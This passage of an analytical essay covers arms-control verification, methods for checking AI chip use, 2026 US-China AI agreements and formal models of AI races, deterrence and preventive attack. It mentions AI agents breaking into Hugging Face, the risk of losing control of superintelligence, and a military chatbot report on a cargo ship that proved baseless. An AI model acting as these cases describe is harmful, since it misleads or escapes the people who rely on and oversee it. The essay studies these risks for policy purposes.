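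The Soviet change of mind has simpler explanations. The Moscow system was expensive and did not work well. From 1967 the Soviet Union also faced the prospect of an American system built with better technology, which gave it a good reason to want limits whether or not it accepted the theory. By about 1970 it had caught up in ICBMs, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. The timing fits these explanations better than Adler's, since Soviet scientists had heard the argument by 1964 and their government still rejected it in 1967.

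Adler's account is more convincing on the American side. A country with better technology would normally want to use it, but the United States agreed to give up most of its advantage. Opposition in Congress to the cost of missile defence was part of the reason, but scientists had supplied many of the opponents' arguments. The experts also gave the negotiators a shared vocabulary, but they did not give the two governments the same beliefs. The Soviet armed forces went on planning to fight and survive a nuclear war. Each side had to know what the other would do under the treaty, but they could have different reasons for doing it.

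### Letting the other side look

The ABM Treaty also let each government check the other's compliance without taking its word. Under Article XII, each side would use its own "national technical means," which in practice meant mainly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites when they were used this way, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The treaty set up a commission where the two sides could privately question anything suspicious.

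Satellite photographs had ended American belief in the missile gap in 1961, but the United States at first kept what it had learned secret. After the 1972 treaty, the American and Soviet governments each knew what the other could see and had agreed in writing to let it look. They could keep up this arrangement without telling the public much. The treaty did not mention satellites by name, and the United States did not officially admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978.

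The arrangement could not make anyone comply. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty did not allow a radar in that place facing that direction. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, and its foreign minister did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. For six years the two sides had known the same physical facts while publicly disagreeing about what they meant.

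### When inspection helps an attacker

An arms control agreement needs enough inspection to assure each side that the other is complying, but that much inspection may also show an attacker where to strike. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Satellites could count missile silos without making them much easier to destroy, but most weapons are harder to inspect safely.

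An agreement is possible only if a state can allow enough inspection to reassure its rival without endangering itself. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between reassurance and security in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Iraq had reason to fear inspections. American newspapers reported in 1999 that information from United Nations inspectors had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. Saddam Hussein wanted to hide his weakness from Iran, but also had to worry that inspectors looking for weapons would learn where he slept.

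Clever design can sometimes bring *a* below *s*. A mobile missile is safe only while the enemy doesn't know where it is, so a government can't let inspectors follow it. From 1988, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. They could check what came out of the gates without learning where the missiles went.

AI makes it harder to design an inspection that proves a capability without compromising it. An inspector who copies the files that make up a trained AI model has the model, whereas a missile inspector can't take the missile. A government could prove that its AI can break into a rival's power grid by having it break in, but the rival would then repair the flaw. Sharing test results would reveal less, but the rival would have to believe that the government ran the tests honestly and on its best model. A similar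 conflict led Anthropic to withhold most of METR's best evidence from the public.

Military and civilian AI also run on the same chips. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is spread throughout the economy. AI has both problems, so a country might have to open its banks and hospitals to inspection as well as its bases.

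### Checking claims about AI

According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a country that promised not to build threatening AI would have to prove both that the AI systems its rivals know about lack dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them, and that it has no powerful systems its rivals don't know about. The second is difficult to prove because it is a claim that something does not exist. Proof of the first can go out of date within days, because anyone who has a model's files can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Patell and Guest call the technology for checking such claims "relatively nascent."

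Much recent research is on ways to check how a country uses its AI chips without revealing what the country is building. A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues sets out six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, such as inspectors and whistleblowers.

A check with attached devices might go like this:

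1. The owner of a data centre declares what work its chips are doing.
2. A device on the cables records a digital fingerprint of the data passing through. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would change it.
3. Inspectors pick some pieces of work at random.
4. A sealed computer that both governments trust runs those pieces again and compares the fingerprints.
5. The inspectors learn only whether they match.

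If 1% of the work in a data centre breaks the agreement, inspectors who check 300 pieces have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. But the method can't detect violations at an undeclared data centre, and it is hard to build a computer that both the American and Chinese governments would trust. A matching fingerprint also shows only that the chips did the declared work, and the two sides could still disagree about whether the resulting model is dangerous.

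The table compares the main options. The judgement that built-in limits are years away comes from their own designers, whom Patell and Guest quote.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and electricity records | Where the large data centres are | Can't show what runs inside | In use |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | May expose other secrets; whistleblowers need protection | Needs political agreement more than new technology |
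| Devices attached to chips | Whether chips did the declared work | Misses undeclared data centres | Some parts not yet built or tested |
| Limits built into chips | Whether chips can do forbidden work | Chips already sold don't have them | Several years away |

All four methods work best if dangerous AI needs a great many chips, which Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models make less certain.

AI companies have begun to ask governments for such systems. Dario Amodei told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that countries should start with a small agreement all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's compliance, and then a global alert system (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The United States and China have so far started with alerts.

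### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* (in Vietnamese) notes that both governments' summaries of the meeting included this pledge, so each could see that the other had endorsed it.

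President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, but mattered more for opening talks than for settling anything. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of this meeting and the September meeting that followed.

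A reported near miss shows why rival governments might need to know the same thing. According to a column on Huxiu, which retells a CNN report of 18 September, American military analysts had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and said it was baseless. CNN cited four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

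On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Roytburg, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, and China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Neither government has connected the meeting with the ship. The column on Huxiu connects them based only on the order of the dates.

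Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September the Chinese side published a list of eight results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents." The American fact sheet is almost the same, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence," or SI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use this term. The Chinese list doesn't mention such an agreement and uses "AI". The difference is probably harmless, but it shows that the two governments' written accounts of their agreement differed even on the name of the technology, the easiest point to settle.

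Their leaders also described the purpose of the talks differently. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," and that China wanted the same.

The channel is mostly undefined. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end. The column on Huxiu adds that China does not want the United States to decide alone what threatens national security.

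Even over a working line, governments could only make claims, not prove them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, asks what would happen if AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into Chinese or American infrastructure. It is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately, since a guilty government would also deny it. Records of the agents' instructions would be better evidence, but they might expose how the agents work, so the two governments would do well to agree in advance which records to share. In the case of the cargo ship, China's denial would have meant little, but an offer to open the containers at the next port could have settled the matter.

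Regular use can make such a line more valuable. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have handled a few small incidents together have some basis for judging whether the other side reports honestly. The armed forces are building a similar habit. Xinhua's list includes a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a military working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid miscalculation.

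Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange may be the most useful part of the plan, because if both governments used the same tests, a published score would mean the same thing in Beijing as in Washington. Sharing test methods would also reveal less than sharing models, though a list of tests still shows what a government is worried about and what it might fail to notice.

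Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (in Czech). The White House had published no account of the meeting by 20 November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes.

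Bessent's wording is ambiguous. In the same interview he spoke of "any military decisions" and of "major" operations, which are very different rules. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at the start. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outside observer who sees a person press a button cannot tell whether that person has thought about the decision.

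| Meeting | Reported by both governments | Reported by one only | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | – | How to check it |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Agreement to say "super intelligence" (US) | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| November 2026 | Human control of AI, in general terms | A human in every major military operation (US) | What "major" and "involved" mean |

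The 2024 pledge was narrower than the one Bessent described, but it was closer to common knowledge. If China's leaders took what was said in Shenzhen as a general remark about human control, the United States may now be counting on a promise that Beijing doesn't think it made. The two governments could easily fix this by publishing the same sentence. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

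On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Unlike the scientific panels' reports, the compact would ask governments to commit themselves. If all the G20's members, including the United States and China, signed the same text, each would know exactly what the others had accepted. Getting them to sign will be hard. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and the independent checks would run into the same conflict between openness and security as any other inspection.

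### Showing what one intends

Even perfect inspection would show China only what American AI can do, and China would also want to know what the United States would do with it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show *restraint*, which they define as choosing not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made it easy to do so. They hope that showing restraint would make a preventive war less likely.

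Restraint is hard to prove for two reasons. The first is what Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. A country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will behave once nobody can punish it, and a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the country vastly richer. The second, the *type shift problem*, is that intentions change. A president may make a promise sincerely and then lose an election, or grow more ambitious as domination becomes possible.

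A government can try to make a promise believable by making a sacrifice, but the timing of the sacrifice matters. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a restrained leading state, and 500 to an aggressive one that plans to conquer its rivals later. The restrained state might give up something worth up to 50 now to prove its good faith, for example by scrapping some weapons. The aggressive state would give up just as much to keep its plans alive, so the sacrifice proves nothing. A penalty that applies only if the state attacks can make the promise believable. Conquest is worth an extra 450 to the aggressive state, so a penalty above 450 would remove the temptation. The restrained state would lose nothing by accepting this penalty, because it never expects to attack.

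A leader who breaks a public promise loses reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this penalty would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and a dominant country would have less need for a good reputation abroad. Private assurances between diplomats are even weaker, though years of them can give a rival some evidence about whether American aims are changing.

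The United States could also change its own rules to make an attack harder to launch quietly. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say before a first strike. One past bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an AI-enabled strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

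None of these measures would convince a rival that was certain of American dominance and hostility, but real governments are less sure. Suppose a rival would risk war only if it saw at least a 20% chance of losing its independence. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it to crush its rivals. Together, these give a 20% chance of losing its independence, which meets that threshold. If modest signs of restraint lowered the last figure to 60%, the risk would fall to 15% and the rival would wait. The signs might also need to remain convincing only until the rival caught up.

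For a more dangerous situation, Patell and Guest consider having the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips, so the United States would have to strike the host at the same moment. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like this today. In November 2026, its policy was moving in the opposite direction, with new rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

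## Could a shared and accurate picture make conflict or racing more likely?

In some formal models of technology races, rivals can become less safe when they know more about each other, contrary to the idea behind inspections and hotlines. Rivals who learn that they are nearly level may cut corners on safety to get ahead, and a country that learns it is about to fall behind for good may attack. Whether better knowledge helps depends on what the rivals learn, how hostile they are and how much a small lead is worth.

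### When rivals know how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The danger in the model is a disaster during development, such as losing control of the AI, and the teams cannot attack each other.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity* towards that rival, so with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

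Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and both know that one is 0.1 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can overtake it by choosing just under 0.5, which gives the laggard nearly an even chance of success instead of a certain loss. The leader then cuts its own precautions to get back in front, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety level is 0.1. The laggard can't overtake that even with no precautions, so the leader wins, with a 90% chance of disaster. If its lead had been 0.5, the chance would have been 50%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could have taken full precautions.

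By contrast, a team that knows only its own capability can be careful when it is strong, because it expects to win anyway. The main danger is a weak winner, which requires both teams to be weak. When µ is already large, doubling it cuts the chance that both teams are weak by about three quarters, but only halves the chance that they are close in capability.

In a third version, teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

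| Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but AI companies test their own models and can't go back to it. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, where full knowledge is sometimes safer and sometimes less safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high or skill matters a lot, but note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

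The model also leaves out mistaken beliefs. A team may be uncertain about its rival, but it always knows the true odds. The model therefore compares full knowledge with well-calibrated uncertainty, and we can learn little from it about a government that is confident and wrong, as the US Air Force was about Soviet missiles.

### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker performer win sometimes. A country's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, and country i beats country j with probability

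exp(m ki) / (exp(m ki) + exp(m kj)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Two evenly matched countries with a safety level of 0.8 and an enmity of 1 each have a 50% chance of winning. The winner has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, so the race is worth 0.40 to each country. If one of them cuts its safety level to 0.7, it gets a lead of 0.1. When m is 20, that lead gives it an 88% chance of winning and raises the value of the race for that country to 0.62 (88% of 0.7), so it gains from the cut. When m is 2, the same cut lowers the value to 0.38.

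Learning that they are far apart has the opposite effect. When m is 20, a country a full unit behind gains almost nothing from the same cut. The leader knows this, so it can be careful.

Telling rivals about each other therefore produces some very dangerous races and some very safe ones. In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. As m falls, level rivals gain less by cutting corners, and each can see that the other gains less too, so both quickly become more careful. Countries that know only their own capability respond less to a fall in m. Even in very decisive races, the difference between public and private knowledge can be small. With the same µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49% in both cases if luck can't change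 who wins.

Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for Americans to forecast when they would finish. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this led the United States to spend more on the bomb and give less weight to safety. But the country had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the change.

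Emery-Xu and colleagues' other historical cases are suggestive at best. They treat the space race after Sputnik as an example of close rivals taking risks in public, but admit that it was probably safer than many other technology races. Most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. The ICBM race supports sharing accurate information. The United States rushed because it wrongly thought it was behind, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this.

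Nobody has measured m for AI. More computing power improves models fairly reliably, which suggests that a lead in resources is decisive. But much recent progress came from better algorithms, and it is hard to predict who will find the next one.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner's systems can cause a disaster, but with AI the loser's could too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, the risk rises whatever the countries know. Both countries take fewer precautions, because precautions protect a country less when it could still suffer from the other's carelessness.

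### Uncertainty about the technology

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when it would be in a country's own interest to pause work on superintelligence. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses has no such risk but is less likely to win. If a country loses control, both countries lose C, where a safe win is worth 1.

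They use the same formula for the chance of winning, except that they write it with a measure of technological uncertainty, σ, which equals 1/m. For two equal countries in a race where the winner takes everything, it gives these results:

| | σ = 0.1 (m = 10) | σ = 0.2 (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by racing while the other pauses | 82% | 68% |
| Pausing is best if the other pauses, when C is at least | 1.6 | 0.8 |
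| Pausing is best even if the other races, when C is at least | 8.9 | 2.2 |

If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, the more uncertain countries will pause regardless of what the other does, while the less uncertain ones will pause only if each trusts the other to pause too.

This moderate uncertainty is about whether extra effort will produce superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause easier, so their result is not evidence for hiding capabilities from rivals. It also shows that a pause becomes more attractive as governments come to believe that losing control would be very harmful. If that belief is accurate, spreading it makes racing less likely.

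Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The paper's 15% risk figure comes from surveys of experts, whose answers vary widely.

### Watching for a rival to stop

Rivals may also need to know what the other side is doing, even if they can't tell how capable it is. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

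Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies in this position, and note that the model may also fit countries. Each company improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. As long as either continues, there is a risk of a disaster that ruins both. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, neither will go past a certain point. A company can stop there because its rival will see this and stop too.

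If companies are slow to detect that a rival has stopped racing, the one that stops falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race forever. But the delay has to be very long. In one of the paper's numerical examples, if we take the model's unit of time to be a year, a continuing race leads to disaster after one year on average, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if it takes more than 15 years on average to detect that a rival has stopped.

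Distrust makes monitoring matter much more. Suppose each company in the same example thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Both could still stop on an agreed date if detection took more than about 2.3 years on average. If it took between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather keep going until it saw that the other had stopped, so neither would stop. Below about seven months, stopping becomes worthwhile again because a company that stops first can count on a quick response.

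So a modest improvement in monitoring can wreck an agreement that a large improvement would support. The exact figures depend on the example, but governments could plausibly face the same problem. If two governments could check on each other after a year, each might be tempted to wait a year before keeping its side of the agreement.

### A race between strangers online

People don't always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won a prize,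 but a winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices.

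They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Among players who had just played safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe move rather than a safe one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe move while their opponent played safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

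Every player could see the opponent's moves, risk and progress, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have made the race safer. Its conditions were also very different from those facing a head of government. The players were strangers, more than half from South Africa or Poland, who couldn't negotiate and had no advisers, voters or armed forces. A race lasted about nine rounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had it, whereas losing control of a powerful AI could hurt everyone. At most, the results suggest that seeing one rival act recklessly may lead another to do the same.

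### Would informed governments deter, cooperate or attack?

Countries cannot attack their rivals in any of these models. Writers who do consider attacks often assume that superintelligence would give one country a decisive strategic advantage and that other governments know this, but they reach very different conclusions.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that fear of sabotage by rivals will deter countries from trying to dominate the others through AI. Rivals could tamper with a country's training runs, attack its power supply or, in the extreme, fire missiles at its data centres. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

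Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists and needs no long treaty negotiations, as long as "states collectively recognize their strategic situation." They also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's proposal, except that the common knowledge would include a threat.

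Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives rough odds for each, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- If so, it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

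Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, so the deterrence comes with considerable danger.

The threat might fail for several reasons. AI progress has no obvious line that would justify an attack if crossed, so the leader could advance in small steps. China might fear American retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying. The United States might think China was bluffing. In response to some of these points, Delaney says that China could start with minor sabotage, which would show it was serious and leave time to negotiate.

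MAIM also requires that rivals be able to see and damage each other's AI projects. Delaney notes that someone who favoured MAIM might therefore oppose the strictest cybersecurity for AI companies. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists, who could use some of the same security weaknesses.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence could defeat any army, rivals would have good reason to attack before it was finished, and losing control of it would be catastrophic. Even a successful American project could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments should prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and so should cooperate.

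They call this a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do so. With payoffs like these, verification would not have to be close to perfect.

The result depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each country would do better to race, whatever the other did. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might see the situation this way, and so might a leader who expected to be one of the few holding power afterwards. Governments can agree on who is ahead and still disagree about whether racing is a mistake.

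Katzke and Futerman also assume that others could easily spot a superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres. That assumption is less certain because many of Anthropic's 2026 models used less computing power than outsiders had guessed.

The third possibility is preventive attack, which in Fearon's account comes from a commitment problem and so doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge its appeal, noting that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. According to Katzke and Futerman, a country could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, didn't know how near it was, or thought they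 could get there first. In the first two cases, giving rivals a more accurate picture could make war more likely.

But the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme. If Fearon is right that AI won't make a disarming strike reliable, the main danger is that a government will wrongly believe otherwise.

A government that fears a preventive attack can also try to make one less attractive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sets out three ways to do this: protecting or hiding AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. These can conflict, since hiding facilities makes them harder to hit but also makes it harder to reassure the rival. Threatening to retaliate is a weak deterrent to secret sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

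### Does talk of a race create one?

Critics of race talk say it can bring about the race it describes. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It will race, because 10% is less than 20%. If it had put that chance at 5%, it would have held back.

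Speeches and reports that raise the American estimate from 5% to 20% could therefore start an American project even if China had no plans for one. The American project would then give China a reason to begin its own, and the false prediction would come true.

American statements can have the same effect on China. Katzke and Futerman point out that advocates of an American lead give China and Russia clear reasons to worry. In 2024, for example, Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 argument by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that race rhetoric might undermine cooperation on responsible AI development.

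Talk of a race could plausibly help to start one, as fear of a German bomb that didn't exist helped to start the Manhattan Project. But it is hard to tell how much of the present competition comes from such talk, because companies would be competing for customers anyway. This concern also applies most strongly to exaggerated talk, which an accurate shared picture would help to correct. If China isn't racing to superintelligence, good evidence of that would make American leaders less likely to think it is.

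True statements can also do harm, because if both countries are racing and this becomes common knowledge, each has less reason to hope the other will stop. But refusing to discuss a real race wouldn't end it, and governments can't negotiate limits on something they won't admit is happening.

Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that leaders who believe hype about fast and certain progress may take needless risks. They gave the excitement about language models as an example and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, so what sounds like hype may be closer to the truth than the expert consensus.

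### The case for ambiguity

If evenly matched rivals are more dangerous when they know they are evenly matched, it might be better not to tell them. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer South Africa as an example. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990. South Africa still drew suspicion, and the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but no rival started a race in response. This is only one case, and few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known.

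Ambiguity about how a country would respond can also help deter others. Delaney observes that NATO has no precise rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is still more cautious than it would be if NATO never responded. China could deter the United States from racing in the same way, without saying exactly what would make it act. Both governments can know that a threat exists without knowing where the line is, but one of them may then cross it by accident.

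In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that ambiguity about capabilities is the main danger. Kreps thinks governments are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks as well as people. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the problem, because competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps is mainly worried about governments misjudging one another, while Brundage is also worried about accidents and misuse. A fast, open race could make misjudgment less likely but accidents and misuse more likely. However, governments could share more information without building AI any faster.

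Cotton-Barratt answers such arguments by saying that hiding information is unreliable, and there are good reasons to agree. A large AI project is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and employs many people who might talk or be bribed. A rival that uncovers a secret is likely to wonder why anyone hid it, as Stalin presumably did when his spies told him about the Manhattan Project.

Governments also cannot easily hide only the dangerous facts. If they agreed to publish the gap between them only when it was large, each would soon learn that silence meant they were nearly level. To avoid this, they would have to stay silent about large gaps too, and would lose the reassurance that publishing them would have given.

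Whoever decided what to withhold would also need to know the true situation and predict how leaders would react to it. The intelligence failures before the wars in Israel and Ukraine suggest that governments are often bad at predicting this. Keeping particular secrets is easier to defend, because a government can refuse to publish its algorithms or submarine routes and still help a rival see that neither side can disarm the other.

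### When each side is right

The supporters of shared knowledge and their critics are often talking about different facts.

| What both sides learn | Makes racing or war less likely if | Makes racing or war more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart they are | The gap is too large to close by cutting corners, or small leads decide little | They are nearly level and hostile, and a small lead decides the race |
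| How costly losing control would be | They had underestimated the cost | They had overestimated it |
| Whether the other has stopped | The news arrives quickly | Trust is low and the news is only fairly quick |
| Whether each could survive an attack and retaliate | Both could | One is about to lose this ability |
| That power is about to shift | They can make a deal that will last | They can't |

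Whether a lead is large depends on how much time a rival could save by skipping precautions. Suppose skipping all of them would save three months. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 1, a country known to be six months ahead could take full precautions, but a country known to be one month ahead would keep only a third of them. Public estimates mostly put the United States between 3 and 12 months ahead of China, but they cover only released models. If the true gap is near the top of that range, publishing it would probably make the race safer, as long as China didn't conclude that it was about to lose its independence.

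A disclosure can also make war less likely but racing more likely. Two governments that each expect to win a war are less likely to fight once they learn they are evenly matched, but their AI companies may then take more risks to get ahead. Governments that plan to reveal a close race would therefore benefit from agreeing on minimum precautions first.
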